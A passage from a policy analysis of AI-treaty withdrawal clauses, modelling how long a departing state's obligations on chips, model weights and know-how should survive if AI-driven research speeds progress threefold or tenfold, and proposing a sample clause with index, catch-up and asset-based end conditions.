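A long survival period can also bind a withdrawing state for longer than the members that stayed. Finke recommends that the agreement end after five years, with a possible extension of two. If a state withdrew after three years under a five-year survival clause, it would remain restricted until year eight, at least a year after the other members were free. That would give it good reason to object and other states good reason to hesitate before joining.

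## If AI progress speeds up

An agreement might also fail to slow AI, or collapse just as progress takes off. Fast progress here means that AI systems do much of the research that improves AI, usually called recursive self-improvement, so that years of gains fit into months. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the threshold for this in Anthropic's safety policy. The company reaches it when capabilities improve twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause of the speedup.

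Let k be the factor by which AI progress speeds up. Dividing the survival period by k would shorten five years to 20 months if k is 3, or to six months if k is 10. This roughly works if the period is based on the market value of an old model. It doesn't work for the chips' share of world capacity, which depends on how fast factories make new chips. If the period is based on the chips' absolute ability, dividing by k would release the state from its obligations earlier, even though faster progress also makes its chips dangerous earlier.

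### Ideas or experiments

Tom Davidson works at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) divides the feedback loop into three stages. More capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI.

A small change to Whitfill and colleagues' research equation describes this loop. Suppose AI systems do all the thinking, and better algorithms let the same chips run proportionally more of them. On a fixed stock of chips, algorithms then improve at this rate:

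rate of progress = k · a · E^(αλ − β)

E is the efficiency of algorithms relative to the start. α is the weight of thinking in research effort, as opposed to computation for experiments. λ, the payoff from extra effort, now applies to thinking as well as experiments, and β is still how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each gain brings the next one sooner if αλ is larger than β, but progress slows if it is smaller.

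For example, let λ be 1 and β be 0.4. If thinking has half the weight, the exponent is 0.1 and progress slowly accelerates. If it has a third of the weight, the exponent is about −0.07 and progress slows down. A modest disagreement about how heavily research depends on experiments can therefore change the prediction from acceleration to slowdown.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, argue that it could. Such an explosion is a runaway version of the feedback loop that needs no additional chips. They think the evidence on past research suggests that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. They also find possible workarounds for two practical obstacles: the months it takes to train a model from scratch and the cost of experiments.

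The more serious objection is that progress may require experiments that use a lot of computation, so beyond some point extra thinking would achieve nothing until more chips arrive. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this one of the strongest objections. In Whitfill and colleagues' original model, only experiments count, so α is zero and progress on a fixed stock of chips always fades.

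The economist Phil Trammell thinks the need for coordination could also cap the pace, in a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Even with millions of AI researchers, someone or something has to divide the work, coordinate it and combine the results. Sceptics also point to data, because past progress relied on ever more of it. Forethought replies that software progress means getting the same capabilities from less computation and data, so the loop doesn't depend on a growing supply of data.

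In November 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argued in a piece for Epoch AI that the debate rested on weaker data and assumptions than most people realised, and called for experiments to settle it. A year later there is better evidence, though most of it comes from inside a few companies.

### The evidence in late 2026

The most detailed evidence is from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, where a small team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying Anthropic. The team reviewed employee surveys, staffing, training computation and the performance of released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 people. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team estimated Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The team was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the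 change, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current speed-up to AI assistance.

The doubling is a rough figure. The factor ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and Lorica notes that it drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

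By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" in the laboratory's own work, although AI had automated some parts of the research with humans still involved. On 29 November, however, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). His remark is more recent but included no measurement, so the October finding is the better guide to how much DeepMind's research had sped up.

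According to Epoch AI, the value of coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers has recently doubled about every month. This measures how much AI the researchers use, and is only weak evidence of how much more they discover. A measure closer to output is the share of working days on which contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, merged code that represented very high effort. That share rose from about 2 percent in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8 percent a year later.

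Broader trends also point to faster progress, but some of the speedup began before AI did much research. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post from early 2026, calculated that the length of software tasks AI can complete had been doubling about every 3.5 months since 2024, compared with seven months in METR's original estimate. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, also began to rise about twice as fast in early 2024. *METR Time Horizons* attributed much of the acceleration to a rapid expansion of reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027.

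The slowdown had not begun by November. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR compared Anthropic's recent pace with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, so the recent doubling comes on top of the one in 2024. The highest score on the Epoch index rose from 166 in mid-September to 174 in mid-November, when Epoch AI reported a record for Claude Fable 5.2. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken about seven months, though a single jump is weak evidence of a new trend.

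In METR's latest tests of skills that matter for AI research, public models kept improving on tasks with checkable answers but did worse on judgement (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If choosing what to investigate remains a human job, it could become the bottleneck even where chips are plentiful.

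Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and did not take part in the Anthropic study, estimates that doubling the overall pace of AI progress would take about ten times as much research labour. Capability depends on training computation as well as algorithms, so if computation grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Research labour is only one input to better algorithms. If experiments matter about equally, labour has to grow by the square of the speed-up, or roughly four to nine times. Cotra's estimate is higher because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about twelve times.

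Davidson thinks METR's result rules out the strongest bottleneck views, since more labour has already doubled the pace without running into a shortage of computation. But he still finds it more plausible that the shortage will appear later.

A k of 3 is therefore close to what Cotra infers for algorithms at Anthropic today, relative to the pace a year or two ago. A k of 10 is hypothetical, and nobody has reported anything like it.

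### The example at three and ten times the pace

The table applies both values of k to the state that withdrew with a million H100-equivalents. It multiplies the rates for algorithms, models and know-how by k but keeps the growth of the world's chip stock at 0.92 log points a year, because better software does not add chip factories.

| Measure | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world chips falls from 5% to 0.5% | 2.4 years | 2.4 years | 2.4 years |
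| Share of effective compute falls tenfold, if the state's own methods improve only at the old pace | 2.4 years | 9 months | 2.5 months |
| Model version loses half its market share | 11 weeks | 4 weeks | 8 days |
| Developers' lead over rivals halves | 12–17 months | 4–6 months | 5–7 weeks |
| Absolute ability after one year, if the state has the new methods | 2.9 times | 26 times | 58,000 times |
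| Absolute ability reaches 200 times its level at exit | 5 years | 20 months | 6 months |

Dividing the survival period by k is right for the chips' share only if chip production speeds up too. The world's stock of chips would then have to grow about 16-fold a year for a k of 3 and nearly 10,000-fold for a k of 10. *Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes a "full-stack" explosion, in which AI also speeds up the design and manufacture of chips, but predicts that it would start more gradually. As long as a large data centre takes two years to build, a treaty should not rely on such a speed-up.

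The state's share of effective compute can fall much faster, but only if other countries keep their new methods secret. Such secrecy is plausible in a software explosion, which Davidson and colleagues think would probably concentrate power in one country or company. If the state could copy every new method, its share would fall no faster than it does now. With a k of 10, the state would fall only about one month further behind each year, though a one-month lag would be a much wider gap than it is now.

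The figures for a model version hold only if buyers respond as quickly as developers improve their models. Buyers probably can't, since they already take a few weeks to adopt a new model. An eight-day half-life therefore mainly shows that the old model would be commercially worthless soon after a state withdraws.

A restriction on the old weights could even stay useful for longer, because open-weight developers may not speed up along with the leaders. Suppose the leader moves at three times the normal pace for a year and then releases a model, while open-weight developers start seven months behind and keep to the normal pace. The open-weight developers would match that model two years and seven months after its release, rather than seven months. If the withdrawing state left with such a model, the restriction would need to last longer than it would have at the normal pace.

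The results are most worrying for absolute ability. Suppose a dangerous model requires 100 times the effective compute the state had at exit. The state's surviving chips could train that model after 4.3 years at the present pace, 17 months if k is 3, and five months if k is 10. At today's pace, a five-year survival period would end shortly after the state reached that point, and so would a period shortened in proportion to k if progress were faster. Faster progress leaves less time to develop vaccines or repair software before the state can train the model, unless AI speeds up that work as well.

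These projections can hold only for a short time. Davidson and colleagues suggest that a feedback loop could raise effective compute by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude before it hits physical limits. At ten times the current rate, algorithmic progress alone would raise it by 20 orders of magnitude in about four years.

The pace might also slow long before that. If experiments are the bottleneck and β is 1, as in the earlier illustration of a frozen chip stock, algorithms that start out improving at three times the pace would be 4.3 times as efficient after a year, compared with 27 times if the pace held. Starting at ten times the pace, they would be 12 times as efficient, compared with 60,000. Whether experiments are the bottleneck therefore affects the result far more than whether k is 3 or 10.

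### A state that keeps improving

The decay rates for models and know-how apply to a state that makes no progress while its rivals advance. A state with a million chips and a model that is good at AI research can keep advancing. It can run thousands of copies of the model as researchers, use their discoveries to train a better one, and repeat. Every chip it kept adds to its research capacity, and its know-how grows even if its engineers leave.

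The date of exit matters because later models may be able to do more of the work of AI research. According to METR, AI assistance was probably not the main reason for Anthropic's faster progress in late 2025. A state that left then, as in the running example, would have taken a model that could help its engineers but perhaps not replace much of their work. A state that leaves in 2027 might take a model that could do most of that work. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 2026 had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, although it agrees that they posed a low risk of catastrophe.

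If the rest of the world is racing too, the state would still fall behind in computation. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computation is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. A state that started level with such a company would have perhaps a third as much computation as the company a year later. If research depends heavily on experiments, the state would discover less each year than its rivals, and its lead would still decay, but more slowly than the table implies.

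The position reverses if the other members have kept their promises. Suppose they have frozen both their algorithms and their stock of 19 million chips, while the state resumes research at three times today's pace. Its effective compute would double relative to theirs about every two and a half months. After 11 months, its million chips could train a better model than all 19 million of theirs could with the old methods. At ten times today's pace, that would take just over three months.

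If experiments are the bottleneck and β is again 1, the state would take about seven and a half years to overtake the members at the lower starting pace and 21 months at the higher one. In either case, the state's relative value would rise after it left, and the share formula would give no end date.

A surviving duty that covers only large training runs would do little to stop this. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has modelled a company that delays a training run by six weeks but carries on with research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the delay would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, an estimate he thinks is slightly too low. The company keeps finding better methods during the delay and uses them as soon as training resumes. A withdrawing state could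 do the same over several years, and the length of its training ban would then be a poor measure of how far it had fallen behind.

### Whether the first months matter most

Some drafters might conclude that the length of the survival period hardly matters. They could argue that if AI progresses as much in a month as it now does in most of a year, the outcome depends on what the state does in the first few months after it withdraws.

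That is right if the state has to compete without access to new methods. At ten times the pace, its share of effective compute would fall from 5 percent to 0.02 percent within six months. Any military or commercial advantage would be gone by then, and extending the obligations from two years to five would protect nobody. A longer term would also not protect restrained members from a state that could overtake them in three months. Even a short gap between its withdrawal and the start of its surviving obligations could be enough for it to do so.

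But a restriction that covers only those months mostly postpones the problem. If the state may not do AI research for six months, it starts about six months later, with the same chips. If the members are still holding back then, the state overtakes them six months later than it otherwise would have. Each further month of restriction delays this by roughly one more month.

If a danger doesn't depend on what other states have, releasing a state later makes the moment of release more dangerous. At three times the pace of progress and with access to new methods, a state released after six months could do about five times as much with its chips as it could at exit, and one released after two years could do about 680 times as much. The greatest danger therefore doesn't come in the early months. This is not a reason to release the state early, since it could reach the same level on its own once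 free.

So the claim justifies obligations that apply without a gap from the day of exit, and it makes notice more valuable. If k were 10, the MIRI draft's 12 months' notice would cover as much progress as ten years at the current rate, and the full treaty would remain in force throughout. The claim does not justify a short survival period, except where the only concern is competition.

### A wait of 60 to 90 days

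The closest current proposal for slowing the loop comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing drastically fast since about the summer, and he called for slower gains in capability. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation, including "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". Under these limits, a developer would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. The wait would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend it substantially. Amodei still opposes a pause in AI development.

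At ten times the current pace (k = 10), a 90-day survival period would cover about two and a half years of progress at today's rate, even though it is much shorter than a clause of two or five years. That would be just long enough for the isolated state's share of effective compute to fall tenfold. At three times the current pace (k = 3), 90 days would cover nine months of progress at today's rate, which is far too short for a tenfold fall.

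Unlike a survival period, the wait applies again to each new model. It also lets the developer continue research with its older models, which limits the delay. Lifland's group generously assumed that the rule would take effect in January 2027 and cover every incremental improvement. On those assumptions, the group estimated that the rule would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Both figures are medians of very wide ranges.

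Anthropic has said it will voluntarily try a 14-day wait. Lifland expects that continuing this throughout the acceleration would delay the same milestones by about two and four weeks. Those delays are several times longer than the delay from stopping training for six weeks, because the wait keeps the best model out of the research that drives the speed-up.

A single 90-day wait after withdrawal would be much weaker than Amodei's rule, since the state could start using its newest model on day 91 and never wait again. Even repeating the wait would not be enough for someone who shares Lifland's view of the risk. He thinks making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown, and that this probably requires an international agreement because the American lead over China is much shorter than that. A former member whose obligations ended after a few months could end such a slowdown while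 the others still needed it.

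## Ending the period without a fixed number of years

The right survival period for the same million chips could be anything from a few months to several decades, depending on how fast AI progresses after a state leaves. The drafters won't know that pace when they write the clause, so they could specify what has to happen before the obligations end instead of setting a date.

Few treaties use conditions instead of a fixed number of years to end obligations. None of the arms-control and environmental treaties Finke surveyed lists conditions that would end the whole treaty. But *Sunset Clauses in International Law and their Consequences for EU Law* (Kouroutakis, 2022) distinguishes clauses that end on a date from clauses that end on a condition, so the idea is familiar to lawyers. The most useful models come from nuclear inspections, trade secret cases and controls on chip exports.

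### A fixed number of years

A withdrawal from the Energy Charter Treaty takes effect a year after notice, according to ClientEarth's *Energy Charter Treaty Reform*. The treaty's 20-year clause starts only then, so the whole process takes 21 years. Kouroutakis justifies such clauses in investment treaties on the grounds that they protect investors who have already committed money, and that they offer legal certainty while leaving governments free to change course. These reasons support a long period but don't explain why it should be 20 years. The EU's investment agreements with Singapore and Vietnam serve the same purposes, but one has a 20-year clause and the other a 15-year one.

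Several European governments wanted to leave the Energy Charter Treaty because it protects investments in fossil fuels, which conflicts with their climate goals. Baldon and Braoudakis (2022) describe the treaty's 20-year clause as one of the major arguments against leaving, and a planned reform would not have changed the clause. Kouroutakis concludes that very long clauses place a disproportionate burden on later policymakers, because drafters can't foresee everything.

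An AI treaty could set a fixed limit in one sentence: "The obligations in Annex A continue for five years after withdrawal takes effect." Finke compares ways to end an AI agreement and rates fixed limits high for verifiability, because anyone can check a date, but low for accuracy, because the date arrives whether or not the risk has gone. He also warns that developers who expect a limit to lapse can use the time to prepare. A withdrawing state could design a model and collect the data, then start training the day after its obligations ended.

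### The life of the asset

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. Some of its agreements cover reactors and fuel that one country supplied to another, and by the early 1970s many of its governors wanted more consistent rules for when those agreements should end. In memorandum GOV/1621, which the journalist Varadarajan posted online (*Gov/1621*, 2008), the director general recommended linking the agreements' duration to the "actual use" of the supplied items. The Board agreed in 1973, according to the IAEA's *Modalities of Application of Agency Safeguards in the Middle East* (1989).

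The method relies on an inventory. Once an agreement ends, nobody can add newly supplied items to the inventory, but the obligations continue for everything already on it. Equipment comes off the inventory when the state returns it, transfers it to another country under safeguards, or can no longer use it for any relevant nuclear activity. Plutonium made in a listed reactor also goes on the inventory.

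American law sets a similar condition for nuclear exports. Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act (U.S. Code, *Title 42*) requires the receiving state to guarantee safeguards for as long as the items remain under its "jurisdiction or control", even if the agreement ends. That wording clearly covers equipment in storage, which matters for chips because a state could store them for years.

For AI, the clause could read: "The obligations apply to each chip on the inventory until the state hands it over or inspectors certify that it no longer works. Any model trained on a listed chip joins the inventory." The drafters would not need to predict how long chips last, and the state could end its obligations at any time by handing over the chips.

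The main weakness is that the obligations could last almost forever. A state can't prove that it has deleted every copy of a model, so the model might never leave the list. Half the chips would also still work after about 17 years.

Obligations this long can also lead to disputes over what the state received in return. In negotiating its 2008 safeguards agreement, India linked its acceptance to assurances of fuel for the lifetime of its reactors. The Carnegie Endowment (2008) explained that American law required the safeguards to continue even if the fuel supply stopped, for example after an Indian nuclear test. A state that accepted inspections in exchange for access to chips could likewise argue that its obligations ended when the deliveries stopped.

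Assets that a state makes itself are another difficulty. Varadarajan (2008) pointed out that the IAEA's rules did not say when safeguards on a reactor should end. The drafters of the rules expected every such reactor to come from abroad, under a supply agreement that would specify this. It was unclear what would happen to a facility that a state itself offered for inspection. An AI clause should therefore list all of a state's chips, including those it made.

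The IAEA does not always make obligations outlast a state's treaty membership. Agreements based on its *Standard Text of an Agreement* for members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty stay in force only while the state belongs to that treaty. Inspections under the agreement therefore end when a state validly withdraws, even if its reactors are still running.

### The time others need to catch up

American courts deal with a small-scale version of the know-how problem when engineers take a company's secrets to a rival. Mincom, a division of 3M, spent four years developing a precision tape recorder. The head of the project left before it was finished and helped found Winston Research, which hired many of his former technicians and built an equally precise machine in about 14 months. A trial court banned Winston for two years from using Mincom's secrets. 3M wanted a permanent ban, and Winston wanted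 none.

In *Winston Research Corporation v. Minnesota Mining and Manufacturing Company* (1965), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the two-year ban. It reasoned that the ban should last about as long as an honest competitor would need to build a successful machine once the secrets became public. That was about to happen because Mincom was selling its recorders. The judges considered Winston's 14 months a fair measure of the time needed. They presumed that the trial court had added the other ten months partly because outsiders would first have to work out how the recorder was made.

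They did strike out a ban on using "knowledge of what not to do", because it would have stopped the engineers from using their general skill and experience. Much AI know-how is of this kind, since researchers learn from failed experiments which methods don't work at scale.

Courts can also set a different period for each secret. In *K-2 Ski Company v. Head Ski Co Inc*, a trial court relied on the Winston case to ban a ski maker from using one secret for two years and another for one year.

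An AI clause could end the obligations once developers in two member states have each trained a model that matches the best one the withdrawing state held at exit. The drafters would then not have to forecast how long catching up will take. The main weakness is that the condition may never be met if the agreement stops its members from training such a model.

Finke also uses catch-up time, but to set a notice period for withdrawal. He imagines a country outside the agreement that has been far behind but obtains enough chips for a training run at the agreement's limit and starts building a data centre. A member that wanted to respond would have to leave the agreement before the outsider caught up. At the limit he assumes, one large data centre would be enough for such a run. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale site takes 12 months, and the fastest completion of any frontier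 data centre so far took about four, so he recommends four months' notice. About 72 percent of the notice periods in a sample of 86 international agreements were longer.

The result depends heavily on the construction time used. A typical gigawatt-scale site takes about 2.1 years to build, six times as long as Finke's figure. He acknowledges that construction could get faster, and that his reasoning assumes members cannot reliably predict or prevent an outsider's build-up. His reasoning also supports a short period, because it protects the state that wants to leave. A survival clause of several years would stop that state from responding to the outsider, so the clause needs a way to release the state if the members have to abandon their own limits.

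### An index

An index clause would end the obligations when the state's assets fell below a set share of world capacity or fell a set distance behind the frontier. The closest models are American proposals to limit chip exports to China. In August 2025, John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), proposed a "rolling technical threshold". American companies could sell China chips that were at most slightly better than the best ones it makes at commercial scale, and China's total computing capacity could not exceed 10 percent of America's.

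His draft bill of April 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports Act* (2026), sets more specific limits. An exported chip could have at most 110 percent of the performance of the best Chinese chip. Officials would normally refuse any sale that raised the total for China and several other countries above 5 percent of American capacity.

The United States has about 72 percent of the world's AI computing power, so those two limits are roughly 7 and 3.6 percent of the world total. The state in the running example, with 5 percent, would already be below the first limit when it withdrew and would fall below the second about four months later. A limit of 0.5 percent would be much stricter, and drafters could word it as follows: "The obligations end when the withdrawing state's computing capacity falls below 0.5 percent of the world's."

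Measurement would be contentious. In the American bill, the Commerce Department and the director of national intelligence assess the other side's chips every year. A state that had just left a treaty would be unlikely to trust its former partners' intelligence agencies to decide when its obligations ended. The IAEA's standard agreement offers a fairer model for settling disputes. The state and the Agency each choose an arbitrator, and those two elect a third. If either side fails to choose one within 30 days, the president of the International Court of Justice can appoint one. But the agreement excludes from arbitration any dispute over the Board's findings on whether the Agency can verify that nuclear material has not gone missing.

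A state could also try to manipulate the index. China might show off an advanced prototype to raise the limit on imports, so the bill counts a Chinese chip only if factories make enough of it to meet a quarter of demand. It also counts chips that Chinese companies own or rent abroad. A survival clause would need similar rules. Without them, a state could lend its chips to a friendly country just before the count.

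The choice of measure can reverse the result. In a later letter, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) noted that a Huawei server outperformed Nvidia's on one benchmark, but only by using more than five times as many chips. A comparison of individual servers would put China ahead, even though it was far behind in total capacity.

An index can also go out of date. An American rule from January 2026 caps shipments of each type of chip to China at half the number that American customers have bought. By then, those customers had switched to chips newer than the H200, so their total H200 purchases had almost stopped growing. The think tank CNAS (2026) estimated that China could buy up to 850,000 H200s under the rule. An index based on all the world's chips avoids this problem, but its unit may still need updating. The bill lets officials change their measures after two years, with 90 days'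 notice to Congress, which can object.

With an index, a state that keeps buying chips stays bound for longer, and the drafters do not have to predict its purchases.

If progress stalls, however, the index stalls too. When the world's stock is frozen, the state's share takes 58 years to fall to 0.5 percent. Measurement errors also matter much more. Overestimating the state's share by a factor of 1.5 adds ten years to the survival period when the stock is frozen, compared with five months at today's growth rates.

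Congress may settle for a fixed term instead. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported on 4 December that leaders of both chambers had agreed to add a ban of at least 18 months to the annual defence bill.

### Removing the chips before exit

If a state's chips leave the country or inspectors disable them before it withdraws, only the obligations covering its models and know-how need a survival period. The MIRI draft takes this approach. A clause could make removing or disabling the chips a condition of withdrawal: "Withdrawal takes effect 12 months after notice, or when inspectors certify that no covered chips remain, whichever is later."

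Section 123 is a partial precedent. When the United States supplies nuclear equipment to a state without nuclear weapons, the agreement must normally let it demand the equipment back if the state tests a nuclear device or ends its IAEA safeguards agreement. The rule exempts agreements with nuclear-weapon states, and an AI agreement might similarly fail to cover its most powerful members. A state determined to leave could also keep its chips and declare that it is no longer bound. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many other members still don't recognise the withdrawal.

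Payment might help, since the other members could afford to offer the approximately $11 billion that equivalent new chips would have cost in 2025.

Removal is the only one of these methods that reduces the chips' absolute value, but it has to be nearly complete. If inspectors missed 2 percent of the state's million chips, the remaining 20,000 could still complete a training run 77 times the MIRI limit in 90 days. Scher and colleagues would locate chips by combining supply-chain records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblower tips. That works best if members start counting when the agreement begins, because a state that expects to leave has time to hide chips. A survival clause should therefore still cover chips found later.

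### A sample clause

The clause below combines these methods. It sets only the end of each obligation and leaves the obligations themselves to annexes.

> **Article X: End of surviving obligations**
>
> 1. *Chips.* The obligations in Annex A end for any chip that the withdrawing State hands to a member or destroys under inspection. They end for all its chips when a yearly assessment puts the State's computing capacity below 0.5 percent of the world's, even at the high end of the estimate.
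> 2. *Model weights.* The obligations in Annex B end for a model when a yearly assessment finds that anyone can download a model that matches it in every ability listed in Annex D.
> 3. *Know-how.* The obligations in Annex C end when developers in two member states have each trained a model that matches the best one the State held at exit.
> 4. *Minimum and maximum.* The obligations in Annex C, and those in Annex A for chips that the State keeps, last at least two years. No obligation lasts more than ten years. Any obligation ends early if the members permanently release themselves from the same one.
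> 5. *Review.* A panel of three carries out the assessments. The State names one person, the members jointly name another, and those two choose the third. The panel may postpone the end of an obligation by one year at a time, up to the maximum, if the State could otherwise build a model with an ability in Annex D against which the members have no adequate defence. A year in which the State obstructs an assessment does not count towards the maximum.

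The treaty has to include the panel's power to postpone from the start, because the members can't add it later without the state's consent. The rule about members releasing themselves prevents a former member from staying bound after everyone else is free. It also covers Finke's case, in which an outsider catches up and the members have to lift their limits.

### The clause at three speeds

The table shows how the clause would apply to the state that left with a million chips and a new frontier model, if the panel never postpones and the members keep their own limits. In the frozen case, the members only replace existing chips and stop improving algorithms, and nobody has released a model equivalent to the state's. In the fast case, algorithms improve at three times today's pace, the state has access to the new methods, and the world's chip stock grows as it does now.

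| | Today's rates | Frozen | Three times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligations on chips end | Year 3 | Year 10 (maximum) | Year 3 |
| Obligations on weights end | Year 1 | Year 10 (maximum) | Year 1 to 3 |
| Obligations on know-how end | Year 2 (minimum) | Year 10 (maximum) | Year 2 (minimum) |
| What the chips can do when their obligations end, compared with exit | 24 times as much | Two-thirds as much | 18,000 times as much |

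At today's rates, the clause works well for relative value. The state's share reaches 0.5 percent after 2.4 years, or about 2.8 years at the high end of the estimate, so the obligations on its chips end at the third yearly assessment. The restriction on the weights ends after one year, by which time an equivalent model has probably been available to download for several months. If open models lagged by 14 months, the restriction would end after two years.

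In the frozen case, none of the three conditions is met, so the obligations last until the maximum period expires. After ten years, the state would still hold 3.4 percent of world capacity and could complete in 90 days a training run about 2,600 times the MIRI limit. Members who fear this could remove the maximum for chip obligations. The state could still end those obligations by handing over the chips.

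The index works poorly when progress is fast, because the obligations on chips end in the same year as at today's rates, although the chips can do about 750 times as much by then. Only the panel's power to postpone would keep the obligations in place. The panel would have to judge whether the members' defences were adequate, and Finke calls how best to assess such preparedness an open problem. The members' nominee and the state's nominee would probably disagree, so the third panellist would decide.

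A yearly assessment may also be too slow, since a year at this pace would bring as much progress as three years at today's rate. Drafters who expect a rapid acceleration could have the panel meet every three months. They could also reverse the default, so that the obligations on chips continue until the panel agrees to end them.
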